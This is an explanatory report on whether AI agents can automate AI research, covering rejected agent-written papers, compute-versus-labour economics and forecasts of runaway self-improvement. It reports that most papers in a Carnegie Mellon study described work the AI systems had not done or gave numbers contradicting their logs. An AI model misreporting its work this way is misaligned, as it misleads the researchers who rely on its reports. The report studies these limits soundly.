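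One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data receives data that differ from what it was designed to handle. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, full internet access, GPU credits and $3,000 for its own inference. It could start subagents, consult AI reviewers and check its remaining budget at any time.

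The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the data poorly chosen, the conclusions unsupported and the writing very hard to follow. Yet the agents had handled all the engineering, including debugging GPU machines and using hundreds of GPU-hours to run hundreds of experiments and robustness checks. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The human time needed to carry out an experiment had fallen almost to zero, but the agents still made no substantial progress on the questions.

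The logs show that the agents gave up their first hypotheses, which resembled the researchers' own early ideas, after only small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the persona project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left and could have started again, but instead it wrote a paper arguing that the detector was impossible. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts don't show that no method can work.

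Criticism didn't help much either. The AI reviewer that the agents consulted did not recommend acceptance in any of the 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents spent less than half of their inference budget. Kirgis and colleagues think that agents misjudge how much they can do in a few hours, perhaps because they learned about deadlines from text written by people.

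A different model in different software had similar problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex on the detector question, found a real dataset to test its ideas on, which was an improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate at a larger scale.

This study's results may not generalise far. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The core team is also known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. Kirgis and colleagues discuss these biases and have released the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. It is also unclear how much a lab needs the originality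 that a conference paper requires, since a lab can gain a lot from a faster kernel or a better learning rate.

Later tests with newer models haven't overturned the result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from an evaluation called InnovationEval. Inc. Russia reports that in a Carnegie Mellon University test, nine systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each worked on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers they produced met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems.

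Kirgis and colleagues found no invented results in their final papers, but about 114 of the 135 papers in the Carnegie Mellon study failed a check of scientific integrity. Most often, the papers described work the systems hadn't done. Some gave numbers that contradicted the system's own log. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six systems passed on none. Astra may have had an advantage because it was also the judge, and human scientists agreed with its assessments of quality only about two thirds of the time. If a lab had to check most of its agents' reports for invented results, the checking would take up much of the time saved on running experiments.

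### Who chooses the better next step?

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement on a smaller scale. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models only the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was told how the session had ended, then judged whether the researcher's choice or the proposal was better.

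Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, chance could shift each percentage by about eight or nine points in either direction, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The test can't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. Anthropic acknowledges this and ran the same test on another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong. There, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

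Together, the two results give an idea of what an unselected sample might look like. Let w be the fraction of all decisions that resemble the detours. If the 20% also holds for Mythos Preview, it would beat the researchers on

w × 64% + (1 − w) × 20%

of all decisions. This exceeds half only if w is greater than about 68%, meaning that more than two thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be detours. That seems unlikely for experienced staff. A more realistic use for the model would be to warn researchers when they may be going off course, but then it would also have to recognise when they are right.

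### Amdahl's law

The steps that agents do badly have a large effect on the total, even if they take up little time at first. In computing, this is known as Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose an experiment needs ten hours of human work. If agents make seven hours of that work ten times faster, that part takes 0.7 hours. The other three hours remain, so the total is 3.7 hours, a speedup of 2.7 times. If agents speed up nine of the ten hours by the same factor, the total is 1.9 hours and the speedup is 5.3 times.

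| Share of the work that becomes faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making agents faster at the tasks they already do soon adds little. If 70% of the work is automated, speeding that work up 100 times instead of 10 raises the overall gain only from 2.7 to 3.3. Automating another 20% of the work, even at the lower speed, would nearly double the gain of 2.7. Automation also raises the share of the researcher's time on the experiment taken up by the three difficult hours, from 30% to 81%.

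Checking the agents' work reduces the gain further. If people can't trust the results and need one more hour to review them, the total rises from 3.7 to 4.7 hours and the gain falls from 2.7 to 2.1 times. The loss is larger when agents automate more of the work. With 90% automation, the same hour reduces the gain from 5.3 to 3.4 times.

The formula can also be used to compare the staff surveys. Assuming that agents make the work they speed up ten times faster, they would have to speed up 83% of all work to produce the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers estimated, and 44% to produce the 1.7-fold gain implied by OpenAI's survey. Neither survey asked about experiments specifically.

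The number of experiments people can handle depends on how much human time each one requires. In the invented lab described earlier, people could handle 30 experiments a week at ten hours each, and the cluster had room for 100. If agents make 70% of the work ten times faster, people can handle 81, and human time is still the limit. At 90%, they can handle 158, but the lab can run only 100 because the computers are full. Human time can therefore stop being the limit before automation is complete, and how much automation that takes depends on how much spare computing power the lab has.

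*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay that accompanies the study of the two papers, applies the law to progress in general. It argues that if many difficult bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts of the work that suit AI would bring only a small overall gain. This holds if the remaining parts make up a large share of the work and don't get faster. Both conditions may be changing at Anthropic, because Claude has begun to take over some of the reviewing.

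### Is research taste a lasting limit?

People disagree about whether agents will learn to choose good experiments or humans will still have to do it. The studies above give some support to each side.

The main argument for a lasting limit is that agents improve fastest on work that a program can score, while research taste is needed most where no such score exists. AI as Normal Technology predicts that progress will be quick on measurable goals, such as the efficiency of existing systems, but probably won't lead to broad self-improvement. Anthropic also considers it possible that more data and computing power can't produce the judgement of a great researcher. Labs would then need a new idea, perhaps a successor to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The company thinks this scenario is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has stopped improving so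 far.

The opposite view is that taste is one more skill that models lack until they learn it. Anthropic compares it to explaining why a joke is funny, which earlier models couldn't do, and counts the rise from 51% to 64% as an early sign that models are learning it. The study of the two papers offers a possible way to train taste. AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the agents failed to fix, so the reviewers' verdicts could serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. However, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad. The reviewers may have recognised this, or they may reject everything. Finding out which would require testing them on good papers too.

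Researchers on that study disagree about what the agents lacked. Some blame a lack of creativity, others an inability to let go of a conclusion once they had reached it. The answer matters for the forecast because better software could force an agent to start afresh after several bad reviews or to use its whole budget, but a lack of creativity would be much harder to fix.

Large research decisions may also be harder for models to learn because there are far fewer examples of them than of small ones. A researcher who chooses the next step in a debugging session often finds out within hours whether the choice was good, and a lab records thousands of such sessions. A choice between research programmes may take months to evaluate, and the estimates given earlier suggest that OpenAI ran only about 220 major experiments in 2024. People also have few large decisions to learn from, yet some still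 seem to develop better judgement than others.

The dispute matters less if a few people can direct very many agents. Anthropic argues that progress will accelerate even if Claude never acquires good taste, because people can spend most of their time on direction while Claude does the rest. That division of work would be enough for small experiments on questions that someone has already chosen well. It would help less with the two conference papers, where the agents ran out of good ideas long before they used up their time or money.

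## How far the number could rise if computing power does not

Even if agents take over so much of the work that staff time no longer limits the number of experiments, GPUs still will. With experiment compute fixed, the number of runs multiplied by their average size can't exceed the total, so ten times as many runs can only be a tenth as large on average.

That still leaves a lab a good deal of freedom. Splitting OpenAI's estimated 2024 budget of $4.5 billion evenly among experiments costing $400,000, $4 million and $40 million gave about 4,160 experiments. Running ten times as many would mean adding about 37,500. At $40,000 each, these would cost $1.5 billion, as much as all the near-frontier experiments together. At $4,000 each, which still buys 2,000 GPU-hours, they would cost $150 million, or 3% of the budget. OpenAI could therefore have run ten times as many experiments and kept nearly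 all the large ones, provided the new ones were tiny. Running ten times as many major experiments would have taken seven times the budget, or some way to get more out of each GPU.

### Getting more runs from the same GPUs

Agents could stretch a fixed supply of GPUs in several ways:

- *Fewer bugs and wasted runs.* Without the restart and debugging of its main run, the SmolLM3 team could have run 1.4 times as many ablations.
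- *Earlier stopping.* If an agent watches every run and stops the worse half after a fifth of the planned time, the average run takes 60% as long, and the lab can start 1.7 times as many. The agent will sometimes stop a change whose benefit would have appeared later.
- *Faster code.* OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. Research code could gain as well. Generating attempts at practice tasks took nearly two thirds of the development hours for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, so a 20% saving there would allow about 15% more of these experiments.
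- *Fuller use of GPUs.* If experiments achieve two thirds of a final run's utilisation, as guessed earlier, closing the gap would allow 1.5 times as many.
- *Better choice of runs.* This doesn't add any runs, but the lab learns more from each one. The search method described earlier, which picks each run for the information it should bring, needed less than a tenth of the grid's computing power.

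The first four gains multiply to about 4, but they overlap, because a crashed run counts both as waste and as poor use of the GPUs. Forethought's interviewees also disagreed widely about the value of fixing bugs alone. For small experiments, twice as many runs per GPU-hour seems a reasonable guess, and four times as many seems optimistic. The gain will be smaller for large experiments, because labs already test them at smaller scale and run them efficiently. A lab can also make most of these improvements only once.

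### Agents need GPUs too

Agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. If a lab uses some share of its research computing for agents, the number of experiments of a given size that it can run falls by the same share. At OpenAI, the share used by coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, according to the July 2026 statement mentioned earlier. Since the share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.1%, agents now take the place of 10% of the experiments OpenAI could otherwise run, compared with 1% if it started at 0.01%.

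Other figures confirm the growth in use, but not the share. Median use in OpenAI's research department was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to OpenAI (2026). By mid-August, the typical research employee's agents produced 124 times as much output as in December (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*). The blogger Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the median researcher's daily spending was still around $150 in early July but about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a better model can make researchers want far more inference within weeks.

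The growth continued in the autumn. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that agents' daily working time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16. The median researcher's spending grew 62% from September to October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that spending at the 90th percentile rose from $11,000 to $23,000 a day over the same period.

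At list prices, research inference at OpenAI cost at least about 2% of the budget for experiments and other R&D computing. If this inference kept growing 62% a month, its cost would reach half of that budget within seven months. Either the growth slows well before then, agents become much cheaper, or OpenAI gives up a large share of its experiments.

Agents are coming to need less computing power for the same work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that the computing power a model needs to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Combining this estimate with three from model training gives a factor of 2.5. At that rate, a lab that wanted ten times as much agent labour a year from now would need four times as many chips for that labour.

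How much computing power a lab should give to agents depends on how much labour matters. Suppose research effort is proportional to compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3), in line with the earlier estimate from spending, and agents supply all the labour. The best split gives a third of the computing power to agents and two thirds to experiments, so the lab runs a third fewer experiments than if agents used no computing power.

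An agent's thinking takes up the largest share of computing power when experiments are small. One five-minute run of autoresearch uses about 17 cents of GPU time. If an agent spends even a dollar on thinking up and coding the change, that costs about six times as much as the experiment itself. For an experiment that costs $4 million, even far more thinking would add little to the total cost.

### Can small runs replace large ones?

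The value of a tenfold increase in small runs depends on how quickly an experiment loses value as it shrinks. In a simple model, a run's value grows as its size to the power γ, and the values of separate runs add up. Ten runs at a tenth of the size are worth 10^(1−γ) times as much as one large run. That is 3.2 times as much at γ = 0.5, the same at γ = 1, and about a third as much at γ = 1.5.

A small run can show that code is broken or that a learning rate is far too high, so γ is low for those questions. Experiments on small models may not answer other questions at all. It's hard to see how anyone could have developed tool use or long chains of reasoning with models of GPT-2's ability. Those models failed the tasks whatever researchers changed, so even a million experiments on them would have taught a lab almost nothing about reasoning.

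A model's ability matters more here than its size, though. Si and colleagues' agents improved a reinforcement-learning algorithm on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same number as the largest GPT-2. Better data and training have made small models capable enough for experiments that would once have needed a large one. As this continues, agents will be able to study more questions with little computing power, although questions about the newest abilities may always need models near the frontier.

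Past progress also shows that results from small models can carry over to larger ones. Labs still use the Transformer and mixture-of-experts layers (which activate only part of the network for each token) in models that take far more compute than those their inventors tested. But many published ideas made large models no better, or made them worse, so labs still need some large runs to find out which ideas work at scale.

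### How far labour can replace computing power

A formula from economics puts a number on how much extra labour achieves when computing power is fixed. With equal weights for both inputs,

R = [½ · C^ρ + ½ · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

R is research output, C is computing power for experiments and L is labour. Each is measured relative to its present level, so all three start at 1. σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. At σ = 0, the two are useful only in a fixed ratio, as in the minimum formula for the number of experiments. At σ = 1, the formula becomes R = √(C · L). Above 1, a lab could make progress on labour alone.

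With ten times the labour and σ = 0.5, for example, ρ is −1 and

R = 1 / (½ + ½ · 1/10) ≈ 1.8.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 30 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

A tenfold increase in labour would make research about 2 to 4 times as fast across a wide range of elasticities. For very large increases, the result is extremely sensitive to the elasticity. With unlimited labour, research could go three times as fast if the elasticity is 0.61 and thirty times as fast if it is 0.83. These values are the baseline and upper limit in Tadepalli's study, which took them from Epoch AI's economic model of automation. No one knows the elasticity precisely enough to choose between them.

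The weights also matter. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, ten times the labour multiplies output by only 1.4 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 2.2 at an elasticity of 1, and by 3.0 at an elasticity of 2.

These figures describe research output, not the number of experiments. Even if no GPUs are available for more runs, more labour can still raise output through better designs, theory and analysis. As a rough check, the median answer in Forethought's interviews (3.3 times the pace with 900 times the labour) corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.64 with equal weights, close to the 0.61 in the table. Both values are little more than informed guesses.

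### Two models, opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies did. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the price of computing power and how much of it the company used for research.

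The method assumes that companies buy research as cheaply as they can. When computing becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company should use more of it per employee, and the size of the shift shows how well one replaces the other. In Whitfill and Wu's model,

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research computing power, H the number of staff, w pay and r the price of computing. If pay doubles relative to the price of computing, the company uses 2^σ times as much computing per employee. The constant may differ between companies, since some may simply be more productive than others.

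This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power. Computing had become much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the companies had increased their use of it by a larger proportion than the change in price.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that larger models may need larger experiments. They replaced the amount of research computing with the number of experiments near frontier scale that it could pay for:

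E = x · K / T.

T is the computing power used for training, so K/T is the number of full-size runs the research budget could buy. The factor x allows for smaller experiments. If researchers can reliably predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, labour and near-frontier experiments are useful only together, so ten times the labour with no more such experiments would bring no additional progress. With an elasticity of 2.58 and equal weights on labour and experiments, the same increase in labour would bring 4.6 times as much progress.

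The answers differ because the cost of an experiment fell in one model and rose in the other. One model uses the price of a unit of computing power, which fell. The other uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than pay because training runs grew so quickly. In both models, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. This means they were replacing labour with computing if the price was falling, but had little choice but to pay more if each useful experiment was becoming more expensive.

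We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training every year. They took this ratio from press reports of $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training, which Epoch AI also used to estimate OpenAI's 2024 budget. Whitfill and Wu warn that both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed, and that the one based on near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong because the assumption keeps the number of these experiments constant.

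Even if research computing were always a third of training computing, the second model couldn't show how companies traded staff against experiments. Once it accounts for training, a fixed ratio means the number of experiments never changes, so only the number of staff varies. The ratio probably does change. OpenAI's R&D budget nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, while its largest final training run apparently didn't grow.

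The staff numbers also include sales and operations, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. The companies' own purchases may have affected prices, which would bias the result. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first model were right, adding training computing to the regression shouldn't have changed the elasticity, yet it changed completely. This is a reason to doubt the 2.58 estimate, but it doesn't make −0.10 reliable.

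Whitfill and Wu study the elasticity because it affects whether a runaway acceleration is possible, in which better AI does research that produces still better AI on the same chips. If the elasticity is below 1, labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling, as in the table above. Progress would then keep accelerating only if new ideas became easier to find, which they consider implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, there is no ceiling, so a runaway acceleration is at least possible.

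### Why computing power might not stop an acceleration

Whitfill and Wu cite a summary of this debate by the researcher Tom Davidson. One argument in it is that labour and computing power must be able to replace each other to some extent. Since the early 2010s, the computing power available for AI research has grown by a factor of millions, far more than the number of researchers. If the two were useful only in a narrow ratio, the number of researchers would long ago have become the only limit and labs would see no point in buying more GPUs, yet they still buy more.

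Critics answer that the relevant number is how many near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which may have changed little because final training runs grew along with total computing power. If progress depends on that number, there is no historical evidence of what happens when labour grows a hundredfold and near-frontier experiments don't. This objection weakens the historical argument considerably, but it doesn't prove that the limit is strict.

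A second argument is that a lab chooses how large to make its largest final training run. If it makes that run a tenth as large, an experiment 1% the size of that run also needs a tenth as much computing power, so the lab can run ten times as many with the same total. The lab would give up the gains from scale for a while but learn about algorithms much faster, and it could return to larger runs later. However, this works only if the lessons still hold at the larger scale, and the lab's competitors would be training larger models in the meantime.

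Agents could also become better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. This would raise x in Whitfill and Wu's formula. If experiments at 0.1% scale became as informative as those at 1% are now, the lab could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same GPUs. Their model holds x fixed, so it excludes this possibility. There is little evidence on whether this will happen, although agents are still bad at judging which results to trust.

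### The slow corporation

The earlier thought experiment about the lab with little labour and little time is meant to avoid relying on the formulas. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

| | Slow lab | Ordinary lab | Automated lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at today's frontier labs | Typical of a lab that has hired rapidly | Equal to the world's 100 best |
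| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100-years in total | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The 50 years represent one calendar year for AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people. The argument has three premises.

1. *The slow lab would achieve far less than the ordinary lab.* The proposed guess is that the ordinary lab would need at most a tenth of its year to match what the slow lab does in its week.

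2. *Moving from the ordinary lab to the automated lab is at least as big a change as moving from the slow lab to the ordinary one.* In both cases, working time rises about 50-fold. The number of researchers rises fivefold in one case and 50-fold in the other.

3. *Nothing is special about the amount of labour that labs have now.* If more labour helps a great deal below this point, it should also help above it.

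These imply that the automated lab would be at least ten times as fast as the ordinary one, and the suggested best guess is 20 times. Since the automated lab has no more computing power than the ordinary one, all of that gain would have to come from using it better.

The first premise is appealing partly because of details unrelated to labour. The slow lab has 625,000 GPUs per researcher but can't finish a normal pretraining run in a week, and using 50 times as many chips wouldn't make a run 50 times as fast. A fairer version would give the slow lab chips that are 50 times as fast and let it develop its methods under these conditions from the start. Such a lab would have automated its searches for good settings long ago and would probably train in short bursts. It would still do less than the ordinary lab, but nobody knows how much less.

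To support the third premise, the defenders of the argument imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people. The aliens could use the same doubts to argue that a lab with human researchers would hardly be faster than their own, and they would be wrong. Unless there is some reason to think that returns fall off precisely at human speed, the doubts should also be wrong about researchers who think faster than people.

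There is some reason, though, to think labs may be near the point where losing staff hurts a lot but gaining staff helps little, like the illustrative lab whose GPUs are all in use. The aliens would have far more GPUs than they could use, while researchers at OpenAI queue for theirs. The queue is only weak evidence, but it makes a gain of ten or twenty times less certain than the thought experiment suggests.

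### The limits of parallel work

It is also unclear whether 200,000 researchers could find enough different things to do. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from a difference between research and production. A company that doubles its staff and machines can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice, but if two research teams do the same work, they make the same discovery, and the second one adds almost nothing.

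The usual growth models account for some duplication through diminishing returns to additional researchers, but in these models enough researchers could still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. A factory won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes no matter how many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test an improvement, usually several times. He therefore adds a ceiling set by "parallelization technology", his term for the tools and methods for dividing work and combining the results. In his model, either the amount of labour and equipment or this ceiling limits research, whichever is lower.

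In AI research, the ceiling has two causes. The first is the waiting described earlier, which extra GPUs can shorten only up to a point. Researchers can't avoid this waiting by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, more than any conceivable computer could store. The second cause is coordination. Researchers have to divide up the promising directions, learn from each other's results and combine them, which gets harder as the number of researchers grows.

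Agents should be easier to coordinate than people. A lab can start any number of them with the same knowledge and let them read each other's code and logs, so the switch to automated research could suddenly raise the ceiling a great deal. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Trammell says that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects labs to learn how to make agents more diverse than human teams, but for now they are much less diverse.

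Progress after that jump depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If the ceiling keeps up with the growing number of agents, Trammell's model gives the same results as the usual models. If it rises more slowly than the number of agents but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without end, but this takes longer. If it rises even more slowly, automation may raise the speed of progress once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

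No one has measured which of these cases applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined task, such as making a small language model train faster, and seeing at what size they mostly duplicate each other's work. A lab could repeat the test with better coordination software to find out how far the ceiling moves. The test would cost little compared with a frontier experiment, but it would only show how agents divide up a problem already defined for them.

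Researchers can duplicate each other's work, so 50 times as many might be worth only about five times as many, which is near the pessimistic end of what economists assume about duplication. Such duplication would not reduce the advantage of agents that worked 50 times as fast, but they would spend much of their time waiting for results unless their experiments were very short.

### What forecasters assume

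The AI 2027 scenario, the best-known forecast of rapid acceleration, doesn't hold computing power fixed. Its supplement *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects how a leading AI company would divide its chips.

| Share of the company's computing power | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
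| Running research agents | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Total, in H100 equivalents | 250,000 | 4 million | 15 million |

Dean expects experiments to become the scarce input once agents supply plenty of labour, so he gives agents no more than 6% of computing power. In his scenario, the compute for experiments grows more than 500-fold, from the equivalent of 10,000 H100s to more than 5 million. It also rises from a tenth of the compute used for training runs to 1.75 times as much, so the company could run almost 18 times as many experiments of a given size relative to its training runs.

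Much of that second increase may not be available. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its R&D computing in 2024. Dean's category of training runs probably includes some experiments and unreleased models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if Epoch AI is right, a lab that stopped training final models would have only about 11% more computing for everything else. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess.

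Dean assumes that AI multiplies the speed of AI research by 4 in the first quarter of 2027, 10 in the second, 50 in the third and 2,000 in the fourth. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assumes a multiplier of 25 for an AI that outperforms the best human researchers, 250 for one vastly better than they are, and 2,000 for one much better than people at every mental task. People working without AI would need an estimated 19 years to get from the first level to the second, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years. On fixed computing power, an elasticity of 0.61 with equal weights would limit the multiplier to 3, however much labour the AI supplied. To reach 25, the company would need much more computing power, far more informative experiments, or an elasticity above about 0.8.

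Other forecasters expect much less. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions. The median expert gave a 20% probability that AI progress would become three times as fast in some two-year period before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines the growth of training runs with improvements in algorithms. Both groups thought it unlikely that the growth of computing power would speed up much, and they saw the best chance of acceleration in post-training.

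The forecasters also considered what would change their minds. The two groups' median forecasts were 20.5% and 18% if AI did better than people at month-long, open-ended research projects. Good results on day-long tasks hardly changed either group's forecasts, because many forecasters already expected them. Experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained very sceptical. METR treats the results only as suggestive, because there were 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude on certain questions.

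In Tadepalli's model, AI progress accelerates without end on a fixed supply of chips and people in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varying assumptions. He warns that this share isn't the probability of such an acceleration. But the chips in his model only run research agents. He explicitly leaves out the possibility that experiments need computing power that labour can't replace, so the calculation doesn't answer the question on which Whitfill and Wu's two models differ.

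None of these forecasts gives a number of experiments. The table below estimates how the number would change if a lab had ten times the labour and the same total computing power for research. It assumes that, before the increase in labour, staff time limited the number of small experiments and GPUs limited the number of larger ones. It also assumes that the lab keeps the same split of experiment compute between the sizes.

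| Assumptions | Small runs, below 1% | Major runs, 1% to 10% | Near-frontier runs, 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No savings, and agents need hardly any computing power | 10 times as many, at 10% of the size | 1 | 1 |
| No savings, and agents take 10% of research computing | 10 times, at 9% of the size | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Twice as many runs per GPU-hour (1.2 times for near-frontier runs), and agents take 10% | 10 times, at 18% of the size | 1.8 | 1.1 |
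| Four times as many runs per GPU-hour (1.5 times for near-frontier runs), and agents take a third | 10 times, at 27% of the size | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The third row is the most plausible, given the savings estimated above. In that case, agents could remove the limit on small experiments, as the argument's third premise requires, and nearly double the number of major experiments below near-frontier size. The number of near-frontier experiments would hardly change. It could rise only if the lab bought more GPUs, took them from other uses or made its final training runs smaller. OpenAI's spending on computing roughly tripled from 2025 to 2026. An increase that large would add more near-frontier experiments than any row of the table shows, unless the final runs grew just as fast.

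## What ten times more experiments buys: the arithmetic and the record of other fields

In the most plausible case above, ten times the labour lets a lab run ten times as many small experiments, but fewer than twice as many major ones. The argument's fourth premise is that such an increase makes models improve faster. How much faster depends partly on whether the lab can use all its good results or only the best one.

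### The best of many tries

Suppose a lab tests several candidate optimisers and keeps the best. Assume for now that each test measures quality perfectly and that quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). On average, the best of 10 candidates is 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 better, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. Going from 10 candidates to 100 therefore gains 1.0 standard deviation for 90 more tests, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 gains only 0.6 (calculated before rounding) for 9,000 more.

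A normal distribution has thin tails, so extreme values almost never occur. Some quantities, such as the sizes of cities, have *fat tails*, which make extreme values more common. If the gains from ideas follow a power law, the simplest fat-tailed case, the chance that an idea's gain exceeds x falls as x^(−α), and the expected best of N tries grows as N^(1/α). With an exponent α of 2, ten times as many tries multiply the expected best result by √10 ≈ 3.2, however many tries the lab has already made. With an exponent of 1.3, they multiply it by almost 6.

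If the lab can use every improvement, the total gain can grow in proportion to the number of experiments. In AI the gains often multiply. Twenty changes that each speed up training by half a percent, roughly what Karpathy's agent found, together make it about 10% faster. Two hundred such changes would make it 2.7 times as fast, if there are 200 to find and their effects don't overlap.

AI research contains all three cases:

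- Tuning a setting is a search for one best value, and the gain has a hard limit. The settings from StepFun's formula did almost as well as the best that a full search found, so ten times as many runs could hardly have improved on them.
- Faster kernels, bug fixes and better filters for training data mostly add up. Each part of the system has its own limit, since a kernel that takes 5% of training time can't save more than 5%.
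- New architectures and training methods probably have fat tails. A lab needs only one attention mechanism, but an idea as good as the Transformer is worth more than a great many small improvements. The exponent is unknown.

All this assumes that the additional ideas are as good as the first ones. A lab with good research taste tests its most promising ideas first, so the others are worse on average, and the better its taste, the less it gains from testing them. Suppose 30 of 1,000 ideas would help, and the researchers' estimates of the ideas' value have a correlation of 0.5 with their true value. If both follow normal distributions, the 100 ideas that the researchers like best include about 13 of the 30. Testing all 1,000 would find the other 17, so ten times as many tests would bring only 2.3 times as many improvements. If the researchers had no foresight, the first 100 would include only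 about three of the 30, and testing all 1,000 would bring ten times as many improvements.

### False winners and the cost of retesting

Real tests are noisy. If a test detects 80% of the helpful ideas but wrongly passes 5% of the others, the same 1,000 ideas would yield 24 real winners and about 48 false ones, so two thirds of the apparent winners would be useless. With 10,000 ideas of the same quality, the lab would get 240 real winners and 485 false ones.

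The problem is less severe where more ideas work. At Microsoft, a third of ideas succeed and about 6% of apparent wins are false, according to Kohavi (2022), a specialist in online experiments. At Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, he puts the success rate at only a tenth and the share of false wins at 22%. A test that detects 80% of good ideas and wrongly passes 2.5% of the rest would produce these shares of false wins. If only 3% of ideas worked, half of the wins would be false even with this stricter test.

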